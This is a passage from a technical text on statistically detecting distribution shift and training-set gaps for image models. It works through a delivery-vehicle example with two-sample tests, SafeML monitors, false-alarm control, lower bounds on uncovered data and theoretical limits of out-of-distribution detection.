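Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. They consider it good news that the best dimensionality reduction was the output of the classifier a company already has.

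The average detection rate over all changes overstates how well the tests detect under-representation. The experiment closest to the night pictures removed 10%, 50% or all of the images of one class and left the remaining images unchanged. The KS tests detected this in 7% of runs with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. They detected strong rotations, shifts and zooms in 77% of runs with just 200 images. Each class makes up about a tenth of these datasets, so removing a whole class changes the proportions by only about ten percentage points, compared with 18 in the night example.

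Batch tests were also weak when a change affected only 10% of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit that case better. This is good advice for damaged images, which are unusual individually, but it doesn't help with night pictures because each one looks normal on its own.

Koch and colleagues studied changes in proportions directly. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina from 31,805 patients in California, and compared the full mixture with batches drawn from a single subgroup. They repeated each test many times on new random draws and counted how often it detected the change. The results for the classifier, after training on 1,000 images, were:

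| New batch contains only | Share in the original training data | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with another condition, such as cataract | 10% | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of merely adequate quality | 40% | 14% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Women | 60% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The detection rate in the last row is no better than the false alarm rate of 5%. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a picture of the retina either. When Koch and colleagues increased the number of training images to 30,000, the classifier detected the change in 79% of batches of 500. The other two methods, KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs and MMD with a trained network, never detected it reliably.

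Changes towards rare subgroups were the easiest to detect. White, African and Asian patients were each a small minority in this dataset, and the classifier needed at most 500 training images to perfectly detect batches of 500 images from only one of these groups. For batches of only Latin American patients, who made up 69% of the data, it needed 2,000 training images to come close to perfect detection. This is consistent with power depending on how far the proportions move.

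The classifier was the best test in Koch and colleagues' experiments but the worst at small batch sizes in Rabanser and colleagues', probably largely because the set-ups differed. Rabanser and colleagues had to train the classifier on half of the batch, so with a batch of 100 it had only 50 new images to learn from. Koch and colleagues gave it a separate training set and did not count those images in the batch size, so a "batch of 200" in the table requires a much larger supply of new images. KS tests on the deployed model's outputs need no new images for training, which makes them more practical in the first days after a launch.

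The method also needs a capable classifier. In batches of 200 pictures of adequate quality, a ResNet-50 network detected 96% of the changes, compared with 13% for a network with only four convolutional layers. MMD detected 15%, but on pictures reduced to 96 by 96 pixels to save memory. On pictures of that size, the classifier still detected 66%.

Batch tests can detect a shift even when single-image scores detect it poorly. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to classify aerial scenes from one public collection and applied them to two others, using only the classes the collections share. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% on its own collection to 84.4% on the UC Merced land-use images. Six single-image scores separated these two collections with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77.

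They also divided the new images into windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and ran eight tests from two open-source libraries. Detection generally improved with window size, but how much it improved varied widely between tests. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest gap, detected most shifted windows even at 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, performed poorly at 16 images and improved with larger windows. The best test also depended on the network and the image collection.

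Sixteen images can be enough because averaging their scores reduces random variation. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. The average of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same shift equals 3.2 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it in about 94% of windows.

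These windows were an easy case because every image in them came from the other collection. If only 18% of the images had changed, the average would have moved 18% as much, and the test would have needed about 30 times as many images for the same power. Almansour and Tonguz also measure success only on shifted windows, so a test that flagged every window would score 100%. The delivery company should therefore also try each test on windows of ordinary images before choosing one.

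The company can estimate the test's power for its own case the way Koch and colleagues did. It draws artificial batches from held-out pictures, in which 20% of the pictures were taken at night, runs the test on each batch, and counts the rejections. If the test rejects only a third of these batches, a week without an alarm is very weak evidence that the proportions are right.

### SafeML

Some safety engineers use the size of the difference directly, without turning it into a p-value. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos et al., 2020) proposed a monitor that stores the distribution of every feature for each class in the training data. In operation, the monitor buffers new inputs, sorts them by predicted class, and measures the distance between their feature distributions and the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system uses the model's prediction. If it is slightly too large, the system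 can collect more data, and if it is far too large, the system switches to an alternative or calls a person.

The method offers several distances, including the KS statistic. The Kuiper distance is the sum of the largest gaps in each direction, the Anderson-Darling distance gives extra weight to the extremes, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves. The choice affects what counts as a large change. If night pictures rise from 2% to 20%, the KS distance for brightness is 0.18 whether they are slightly darker than every daytime picture or almost black. The Wasserstein distance is 0.18 times the average difference in brightness between night and daytime pictures, so it is much larger when the night pictures are almost black.

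Sorting images by predicted class hides changes in the proportions of the classes. If the share of pictures with pedestrians doubles but the pedestrians look the same as before, the distribution within each class doesn't change and neither do the distances. The company would have to separately compare the number of predictions in each class, for example with a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones.

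The first experiments used artificial points and network traffic, and gave no rule for choosing the buffer size or the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for choosing both in *Keep your Distance*. They calculated the batch size from the difference they wanted to detect and the statistical power they wanted. For a model that sorts simulated drivers into safe, moderate and dangerous, this gave 91 samples, which they raised to 120 to leave a margin. They based the threshold on the distance between the training data and the examples the model gets wrong, then raised it in small steps to reduce false alarms.

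In their measurements, the distance for wrongly classified examples grew with the number of samples, so a threshold chosen for 120 samples may not suit 1,000. They also tuned the threshold on extreme cases, using batches that the model got entirely wrong and batches that it got 80% right. The distance for a batch with 20% night pictures could easily fall between those two. On German traffic signs, they left one class out of training and found that the distances for correct and incorrect answers did not overlap, but each group contained only correct or only incorrect answers.

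Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replace the yes-or-no alarm with a number between 0 and 1. They build calibration batches with a growing share of inputs from outside the domain, such as corrupted images, and fit a curve that converts the distance into an expected error rate, which an uncertainty wrapper can use as its estimate of scope compliance. They also calculate the batch size without assuming a particular distribution, which raises it from 120 to 140.

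*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists later applications of SafeML, including drone inspection of offshore wind turbines. SafeML's documentation still leaves the buffer size and threshold to each system's designers. Farhad and colleagues derive the threshold from the model's errors, so it helps decide whether to trust the model. To look for gaps in a dataset, the company could keep the distances but calculate a permutation p-value instead of using this threshold.

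### Frames from the same drive

The p-values above assume independent images, but video frames taken close together can be nearly the same. Farhad and colleagues collected their 120 samples in four seconds, at 30 frames per second. For a camera on a street, 120 such frames would be almost identical. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the common two-sample tests, from the t-test to MMD, all of which assume independence. Rabanser and colleagues leave the correlation between neighbouring frames as an open problem.

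Treating frames from the same drive as independent can cause an enormous error. Suppose 2% of all drives happen at night, as in training, and the company takes 20 frames from each of ten random drives. If one of those drives happens at night, 20 of the 200 frames show night, and a test that assumes independence gives a p-value of about 5 in a billion. But such a batch isn't unusual, because the chance that at least one of ten drives happens at night is 18%.

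The safest remedy is to take one frame per drive. If that leaves too few frames, the company can keep them all and keep each drive's frames together when it reshuffles the data in the permutation test. The test's power depends largely on the number of drives, so 10,000 frames from ten drives give hardly more power than 200 frames from ten drives. If the company uses a classifier to separate old images from new ones, it should also split the training and test halves by drive.

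Even independent images have to come from the right period. A batch from one November evening contains only night images, so a test would reject it even if the training set has the right proportions for the year. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes a one-time comparison between two places from continuous monitoring, which compares a recent window with a fixed reference. Continuous monitoring is suitable for detecting seasonal changes. To judge the training set's proportions, the company should draw its batch at random from a whole year of logs, or combine the seasons in their expected shares.

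If the company has deliberately added 500 foggy pictures to the training set, fog will be more common there than in use, and a sufficiently powerful test will raise an alarm. The difference is real, but it isn't a mistake. The company can avoid the alarm by drawing the reference set in the proportions it expects in use.

### Testing every week

A company that tests one batch a week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and has a 93% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Sun and Lampert cite studies in which frequent false alarms led operators to ignore a warning system or switch it off. Dividing the 5% level by 52 limits the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, but each weekly test then needs a p-value below 0.001, which makes it less likely to detect a real difference.

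The weekly tests share one reference set, so their results, like the p-values of single images, are not independent. The division by 52 is still valid, but five alarms in a row provide less evidence than five independent alarms would.

Dolin and colleagues recommend methods for running many tests over time. One of them, SAFFRON, adjusts the significance level of each new test to limit the false discovery rate. Another, e-BH, uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In some settings, one can multiply e-values as data arrive and check the product at any time.

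Night pictures are a simple case of this. The company starts with 1 and, for each new picture, multiplies by 0.20/0.02 = 10 if it shows night or by 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 if it shows day. If night pictures really make up 2% of the pictures in use, the average factor is 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If they make up 20%, the product reaches 20 after an average of 10 to 18 independent pictures.

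The company has to choose the 20% before it starts. If the true share of night pictures is 5%, they are still far too rare in the training set, but the product tends to shrink and the company will probably never get an alarm. To reduce this risk, it can run several such products for different shares and average them, and the 5% guarantee still holds.

### Very large batches

With enough images, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues applied their tests to the original division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers generally treat as random. The tests found a significant difference between the two sets. Many of the most unusual images showed the digit 6, and on closer comparison the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of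 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the difference is hard to see and did no harm.

By the KS formula, the smallest significant gap at the 5% level for a single test on two groups of equal size is about 0.14 with 200 images in each group, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. With a million, an increase in night pictures from 2.0% to 2.2% would be significant. Two real collections of photographs almost never have exactly the same distribution, so the test will usually reject the null hypothesis if the batch is large enough and the chosen numbers reflect the difference.

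A p-value therefore has to come with an estimate of the size of the difference. This is easy for a recorded condition. If 40 of 200 independent pictures show night, the estimated share of night pictures in use is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 26%. If the classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of old and new images, at least a share 2a − 1 of the new images would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the night example, 59% accuracy gives 18%, which equals the excess of night pictures. An accuracy of 50.5% would be significant with 100,000 held-out images, but the corresponding share is only 1%.

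The company can also build a tolerance into the test. Dolin and colleagues do this for a model's performance, where their null hypothesis is that the drop is no larger than a limit chosen in advance. The same form works for proportions. If the company decides that a share in use up to five percentage points above the share in training is acceptable, the null hypothesis becomes

share in use − share in training ≤ 0.05

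With 40 night pictures in 200, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 13, so the company would still reject the hypothesis. It would not reject the hypothesis if 2.2% of a batch of a million were night pictures. The company should set the limit separately for each condition, because a five-point increase in bright afternoon pictures is much less of a concern than a five-point increase in foggy ones.

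## Tracing an alarm to a gap in the training set

When a test raises an alarm, the delivery company has to find out why. The new images may show something that the training set lacks, but a dirty lens, a vehicle in the wrong place or chance can set off the same alarm. Reading the training comparison together with the domain check narrows down the explanations.

### Crossing the two checks

| Inside the intended domain? | Similar to the training images? | Likely explanation | Example |
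|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Gap in the dataset | Wet street at night |
| no | no | Misuse, or a domain drawn too narrowly | Underground car park |
| no | yes | Irrelevant training data | Motorway |
| yes | yes, but the model is wrong | Problem with the model, the labels or the proportions | Pedestrian missed against a patterned wall |

If somebody took the vehicle to the car park by mistake, the images are no reason to change the dataset. But if customers expect their parcels there, the written domain is too narrow. Once it is widened to include the car park, the same images are evidence of a gap in the dataset.

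Motorway images in the training set can waste effort and hide problems. A new motorway image will score as familiar when compared with all the training images, so only the domain check can raise an alarm. The company should remove motorway images before training, as Dario and colleagues did, or at least leave them out of the comparison.

Neither check raises an alarm for the patterned wall, so the company learns of such errors only from labelled images or from accidents. It can then look at the most similar training images. If their labels are wrong, the company should correct them. If the labels are right but such scenes are much rarer in training than in use, that difference in frequency is the likely cause. If there are plenty of correctly labelled examples, the fault is probably in the model. One network that Guérin and colleagues used got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and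 no comparison with the training set could have flagged those images.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make similar distinctions for a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, but the data may be too thin for the model to learn the sign. The model can also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

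*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for dividing a drop in accuracy after deployment into three parts: more of the hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. Only the last part is a reason to collect images of new conditions.

### Sensor faults and chance alarms

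A fault can make images of familiar streets look different from the training data. Hodge and colleagues list cameras that produce blurred images, mountings that wear out and vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius when the system assumes Fahrenheit. With the unit error, the domain check would interpret 10°C on a rainy night as 10°F, or about −12°C, and classify the rain as snow. The company would then attribute the image to misuse, although it shows a gap in the dataset.

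*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

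Since either cause can produce the same shift, the images alone may not show which one is responsible. It often helps more to look at which vehicles raise alarms and when. A fault tends to affect one vehicle or to start on the day of a software update, whereas wet asphalt affects every vehicle in the town on the same evening, and the alarms stop when the road dries. To check for a fault, the company can send a second vehicle down the same street, photograph a test chart with the suspect camera, or run the stored raw file through the previous software version. If one lens in ten is dirty on any given day, images from dirty lenses are part of the target population, and the company has to decide whether to clean the lenses more often or train the model to handle those images.

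If the false alarm rate is exactly 1%, 10,000 independent ordinary images produce about 100 alarms by chance, and rarely more than 120. These alarms tend to scatter over many kinds of street, while a gap in the training set produces clusters. But a search through enough conditions will find a cluster by luck, so the company should look for clusters in one week's images and check whether they recur in the next week's.

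### A lower bound on the uncovered share

The alarm rate also gives a minimum for how much of the input the training set fails to cover. Suppose the company draws images at random from those that passed the domain check, and the detector flags a share r of them. Let a be the false alarm rate on covered images, u the share of images that show conditions the training set does not cover, and d the share of those that the detector flags. Then

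r = ud + (1 − u)a

The company does not know d, but d cannot exceed 1. Therefore r is at most u + (1 − u)a, which rearranges to

u ≥ (r − a) / (1 − a)

With r = 3% and a = 1%, the uncovered share is at least 0.02/0.99, or about 2%.

If the company did know d, it could calculate u exactly. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the notation above, it is

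u = (r − a) / (d − a)

The same 3% alarm rate fits very different values of u:

| Share of uncovered images that the detector flags | Uncovered share of the input |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 3% | 100% |

In the last row, the training set covers nothing that the vehicles meet, yet the detector raises no more alarms than in the first row. If d equals a, the alarm rate is the same whatever u is, so no upper bound follows. The value of d that the company measured on wet streets by day does not rule this case out, because error rates from a validation study can be used only if they carry over to the new setting, as Edwards and colleagues stress.

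A better statistical method would not remove the difficulty. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) study how to estimate the share of a known distribution in a mixture in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*. Without assumptions about the unknown part, the data do not determine this share, because counting some of the known part as unknown always leaves the mixture unchanged. In one of their examples, a detector records gamma rays from caesium-137 together with background radiation that can have the same energies. Uncovered street images can likewise have the same scores as covered ones.

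The data do determine the largest possible share of the known part in the mixture. For any set of images S, this share cannot exceed the frequency of S in the mixture divided by its frequency in the known part. If S is the set of images that the detector accepts, the known part's share is at most (1 − r)/(1 − a), which gives the same lower bound on the uncovered share as before. Other thresholds give other sets and sometimes a better bound. For example, if the detector still flags 2.5% of new images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the uncovered share is at least 2.4%. The company should choose the threshold in advance or correct for having tried several.

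The bound assumes that covered images still raise alarms at rate a, but this can fail when the mix of images changes. Suppose night pictures make up 2% of the reference set and 10% of them raise alarms, compared with 0.82% of day pictures, for an average of 1%. If night pictures make up 20% of the images in use, the alarm rate on covered images rises to about 2.65%. The bound would then put the uncovered share at 1.7% or more even if every image were covered. To avoid this, the company can measure a separately for day and night pictures and weight the results by the proportions in use. If the observed r is 3%, this correction lowers the bound from 2% to about 0.4%.

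The alarm rate and the false alarm rate are also both estimates. Suppose the detector flags 300 of 10,000 independent images, and the company set the threshold on 1,000 reference images. The true alarm rate could be as low as 2.7% and the false alarm rate as high as 1.7%, so a cautious lower bound on the difference is about 1 percentage point. The false alarm rate can be the main source of uncertainty, as in a medical example from Edwards and colleagues. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive. Correcting for test errors reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 uninfected people.

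### Naming the missing condition

To act on the alarms, the company needs to know what the flagged images have in common. It can sort them by metadata and by the similarity of their feature vectors, then display each one beside its nearest training images. For the 300 flagged images, the result might be:

| Group | Flagged | In the whole sample of 10,000 | Share flagged | Nearest training images |
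|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet street at night | 140 | 400 | 35% | Dry streets at night, wet streets by day |
| Late dusk | 55 | 150 | 37% | Dark daytime pictures |
| No common feature | 105 | 9,450 | 1.1% | Very similar streets |

The nearest training images help identify the gap. The wet night pictures resemble dry nights in one respect and wet days in another, which suggests that only the combination is missing. If the nearest training images look almost the same as the flagged image, the alarm is probably false. The man with the mattress would be somewhere in the last group, and only a person looking through the pictures would notice him.

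Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, write that no trustworthy automated method yet exists for identifying the cause of a shift. Conditions also tend to occur together. When Kore and colleagues changed the share of one patient group in their data, they recorded every other category that rose by more than 5% as a side effect. Similarly, if most of the flagged wet nights come from one town in November, the detector may be responding to the town's Christmas lights. The company can test whether wet conditions cause the alarms by photographing the same streets on a dry night and a wet night. If only the wet pictures raise alarms, the wet conditions are probably the cause.

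After naming a condition, the company should use the clock and the rain sensor to count the images in the whole sample that meet it, as in the third column. The two named conditions account for 550 images, or 5.5% of the sample, which is well above the lower bound of 2%. The detector had accepted 355 of these images.

### Whether the gap matters

The direct way to find out whether a gap does harm is to label a random sample from each condition and measure the model's accuracy. The sample has to include images that the detector accepted. Suppose the company labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pictures of wet streets at night, and the model is right on 55 and 80 of them. Since 35% of wet night pictures raise alarms, the accuracy for the condition is

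0.35 × 55% + 0.65 × 80% ≈ 71%

with a margin of about six percentage points either way. The flagged pictures alone would have suggested 55%. If the model is right on 94% of late dusk pictures and 95% of covered ones, then the wet nights are urgent, while the dusk gap does little harm for now. The ranking should also take into account what an error leads to, because a missed pedestrian is worse than a needless stop.

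Even a very large shift can be harmless, as Guan and Zhou (2026) found in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They applied PathGen-CLIP, a network trained on pathology images and text, to tissue images from the five hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection. The reference was the 33,560 images from three hospitals that shared a scanner type. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches from each of these two hospitals, with 5,000 images per batch, half showing tumours. They then compared each batch's distance from the reference with the normal variation within the reference.

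At the fourth and fifth hospitals, the shift was about 25 times the normal variation when measured by MMD or the Wasserstein distance. Measured by the Mahalanobis distance, it was about 130 times at the fourth hospital and 270 times at the fifth. The network's AUROC for telling tumours from normal tissue fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital but rose slightly at the fifth, despite the larger Mahalanobis shift. The 20 batches from each hospital share a scanner and staining, so the study effectively has only two cases. These are enough to prove that a large shift can be harmless, but not to estimate how often it is.

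*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test on a network's features can raise an alarm even when the network's outputs have not changed. The output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so some changes to the features cancel out and leave every logit the same. Badea and colleagues made such changes to the features of 2,000 chest X-rays, at three strengths in each of two networks. A batch test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, but a batch test on the logits raised no alarms.

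Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower resolution. The feature test detected 97% of these changes and the logit test 52%. Three measures based on the outputs were better than guessing the average at predicting how much the networks' probabilities would worsen under an unfamiliar kind of alteration, but neither of the two feature measures was. However, a feature measure gave the most accurate predictions of the loss in AUROC. Both networks were weaker than planned, but two better ones gave the same result when the outputs stayed fixed.

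Badea and colleagues conclude that a feature alarm is a reason to investigate how people took and processed the images, even if the predictions are stable. They also conclude that an alarm linked to harm can justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier model. For the delivery company, the feature alarm is still more useful for finding gaps in the training set.

A model's average performance can also stay stable when the incoming images change. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group, using a model that recognises 14 findings. They compared samples of 500 images from periods a month apart, combining an autoencoder's codes with the model's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the AUROC averaged over the 14 findings hardly changed.

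This is only weak evidence that the shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the average could not measure how well the model recognised it. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings moved more. An average over all streets could likewise hide a failure on wet nights, which make up only 4% of the images.

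Networks also make errors on images that haven't shifted from the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image collections with nine OOD sets. Three sets had new classes, three had changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three had small changes designed to fool the network. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true label of each image as familiar or OOD. Even for new classes, it missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most scenarios, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more in the other two groups, where it also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the best at detecting OOD images were not always the best at catching errors.

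These tests contained a large share of OOD images, so even a perfect OOD detector would probably miss far more than 7% of errors in ordinary use. In the delivery example, the model makes about 470 errors on the 9,450 covered images, plus 115 on wet nights and nine at late dusk. A detector that flagged every uncovered image and nothing else would miss about four fifths of the errors.

Some methods try to recognise harmful shifts without labels. Guan and Zhou measure how far the model's tumour probabilities p₁, …, pₙ are from an even chance:

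C = (2/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

C is 1 if every prediction is certain and 0 if every prediction is undecided. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance dropped and rose by about 0.1 at the other hospital. Changes in C could help the company decide which condition to label first, but a network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, in which case C stays high.

The D3M method, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, looks for disagreement instead. The developers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible logits for each image, from which they can sample alternative answers. For calibration, they repeatedly draw m ordinary held-out images, sample K sets of answers, and record the largest disagreement with the network's main answers:

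φ = maxₖ (share of the m images on which the k-th set differs from the main answers)

After deployment, they calculate φ for m new images and raise an alarm if φ exceeds a high quantile of the calibration values. The idea is that the training data constrain the answers less on images where the network has become unreliable.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this at a false alarm rate of 10% on two image collections where networks are known to lose accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a later, newly collected version of CIFAR-10. In the table, Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and more training at every check. The MMD test uses a learned measure of similarity.

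| Share of harmful shifts detected | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1, MMD | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Camelyon17, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Camelyon17, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Camelyon17, MMD | 42% | 62% | 69% |

In a test of a harmless shift, a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 performed almost the same on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. Because this test used patient records, it is only indirect evidence for images. D3M's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for ten Camelyon17 images, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift.

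D3M should ideally ignore harmless gaps in the training set, such as a lack of images taken at late dusk. That helps someone deciding whether to keep the vehicles running, but not someone auditing the dataset.

### Repairing the gap

The company should collect wet night pictures from many streets and evenings, whatever score the detector gives them, rather than only label the 140 flagged ones and add them to the training set. The detector accepted another 260 wet night pictures, and the model was wrong on a fifth of those that were labelled. The flagged pictures probably show the strongest reflections, so a model trained only on them may still fail on ordinary wet nights.

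Collecting images only after alarms also favours the conditions the detector is good at detecting. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, Kore and colleagues' test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. A hospital that waited for alarms would tend to add X-rays of young adults first. Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to images drawn at random from the logs, including those that raised no alarm. Random images can also reveal errors in conditions nobody suspected.

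Before retraining, the company sets aside some of the new streets for testing and others for the reference set. It then retrains the model on the enlarged training set and recalculates the score and threshold. Even if the score uses a fixed general network, the company has to add wet nights to both the stored training vectors and the reference set, or wet-night images will keep raising alarms after retraining.

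The alarms can stop even if the model has not improved. If the company adds 50 varied wet-night pictures to the training vectors of a nearest-neighbour score, most new wet-night pictures will have close neighbours and pass the check, even if nobody has retrained the pedestrian detector. The retest needs labelled pictures from the wet streets that the company set aside. It should also cover dry streets and daylight, because training on new pictures can make the model worse on old ones. Until the model passes the retest, the company can exclude wet nights from the domain and keep the vehicles in the depot on those nights.

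The regular test sample has to change too. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks an alert system every month on 90 men and 10 women, the same mix as its patients. Suppose there are seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, or 9% overall. If the patients change to 90% women and the error rate for each sex stays the same, the overall rate among patients rises to about 19%, but the old sample will still give 9%. Similarly, if the delivery company finds that 4% of its images show wet streets at night, it should give that condition a weight of 4% in its overall accuracy estimate, even if it labels many more of those images to measure accuracy there precisely.

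Finally, the company runs the detector on fresh images from the logs. Images of wet nights should now raise alarms at about the false alarm rate. If they still raise many more, the new pictures may come from too few streets, or the company may have misidentified the condition. If the overall alarm rate is still above 1%, the company can calculate a new lower bound and group the remaining alarms again.

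## What such checks cannot detect in open environments

An environment is open if nobody can list all the inputs a camera may receive there and those inputs can change over time. A camera fixed above a factory conveyor belt works in a nearly closed environment. The factory chooses the lamp, the distance and the parts, so an engineer can photograph every part from every side. Developers often assume that training, test and operating data all come from one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. This is roughly true in the factory, and the owner can keep it true by replacing a broken lamp with the same model.

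A town street is open in both respects, and no written description of the domain can be complete. A detector therefore has to catch things nobody has described, and several mathematical results limit how well any detector can do this.

### Images that no score can separate

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no test of single images beats chance against every alternative distribution. With practically any score for photographs, many different images get the same score. One can therefore change which of those images occur while keeping the share of images at each score. The result is a different distribution with exactly the same scores, so any threshold flags the same share of images from it as from the training distribution.

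In their example, two features of ordinary images, x₁ and x₂, are independent and each follow N(0, 1), and the score is x₁² + x₂². A threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of ordinary images. In the new images, the two features always have the same sign, but their sizes vary as before. The score doesn't depend on the signs, so it also flags 5% of the new images, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The product x₁x₂ is a better score here. It is negative for half of the ordinary images and none of the new ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. But the product cannot detect a change that doubles x₁ and halves x₂, which the original score detects with an AUROC of 0.60. Choosing another score improves detection of some changes but worsens detection of others.

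*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that different distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. A larger batch doesn't help if the test uses only that score. In the example, separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on x₁ and x₂ would also find nothing, because each feature's own distribution is unchanged. A test on both features together would need few images to detect the difference, since the chance that 20 ordinary images all have matching signs is about one in a million.

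A second result concerns overlap. If the OOD distribution can produce images that the ordinary distribution also produces, Zhang and colleagues prove that every detector makes some errors, even one that uses the exact ordinary distribution. Suppose the delivery company has no pictures of streets covered in thin, clear ice, and the only visible sign of ice is how shiny the road looks:

| Road surface in the picture | Ordinary images | Icy streets |
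|---|---|---|
| Dull | 50% | 0% |
| Slightly shiny | 40% | 20% |
| Very shiny | 10% | 80% |

A detector that flags very shiny roads catches 80% of the icy streets and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary images. To catch the rest, it has to flag half of all ordinary images. No detector can do better, because the images within each row look alike.

The rule with the fewest errors also depends on how common ice is. If icy streets make up less than 11% of the images, it is best to flag nothing. Between 11% and 67%, it is best to flag only the very shiny roads, and above 67%, to flag both kinds of shiny road. The training images provide neither this percentage nor the values in the table's right-hand column.

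### What a detector can learn from ordinary images alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences of this lack of information. They call OOD detection learnable if some training method, given enough ordinary images and no others, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible for the chosen type of detector. The same method must do this for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration, whatever the share of OOD images.

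This is impossible for any family of detectors worth considering if all pairs are allowed. In the ice example, a method that receives only ordinary images must produce the same detector whether ice is rare or common, even though the best detector is different in each case.

Even when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detectors built from standard neural networks can learn OOD detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition only in a technical sense, because the number of possible pixel arrays is so large. Without further assumptions, any image outside the training set could be OOD, so the only safe rule is to accept nothing but exact copies of training images. On a street, that rule would flag practically every image. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024)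 proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold, so the difficulty does not come from choosing one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable, but they also relax the definition, so that a method may keep asking for more images until it has enough. Under this definition, several assumptions make detection possible:

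| Assumption | Learnable? | Is there a fixed number of images that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and OOD images never overlap | no | no |
| They are at least a known distance apart | yes | only if the ordinary images lie in a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, at a limited rate | yes | only if the ordinary images lie in a region of known size |
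| They never overlap, and the ordinary images have a density on a region without dents or holes | yes | no |

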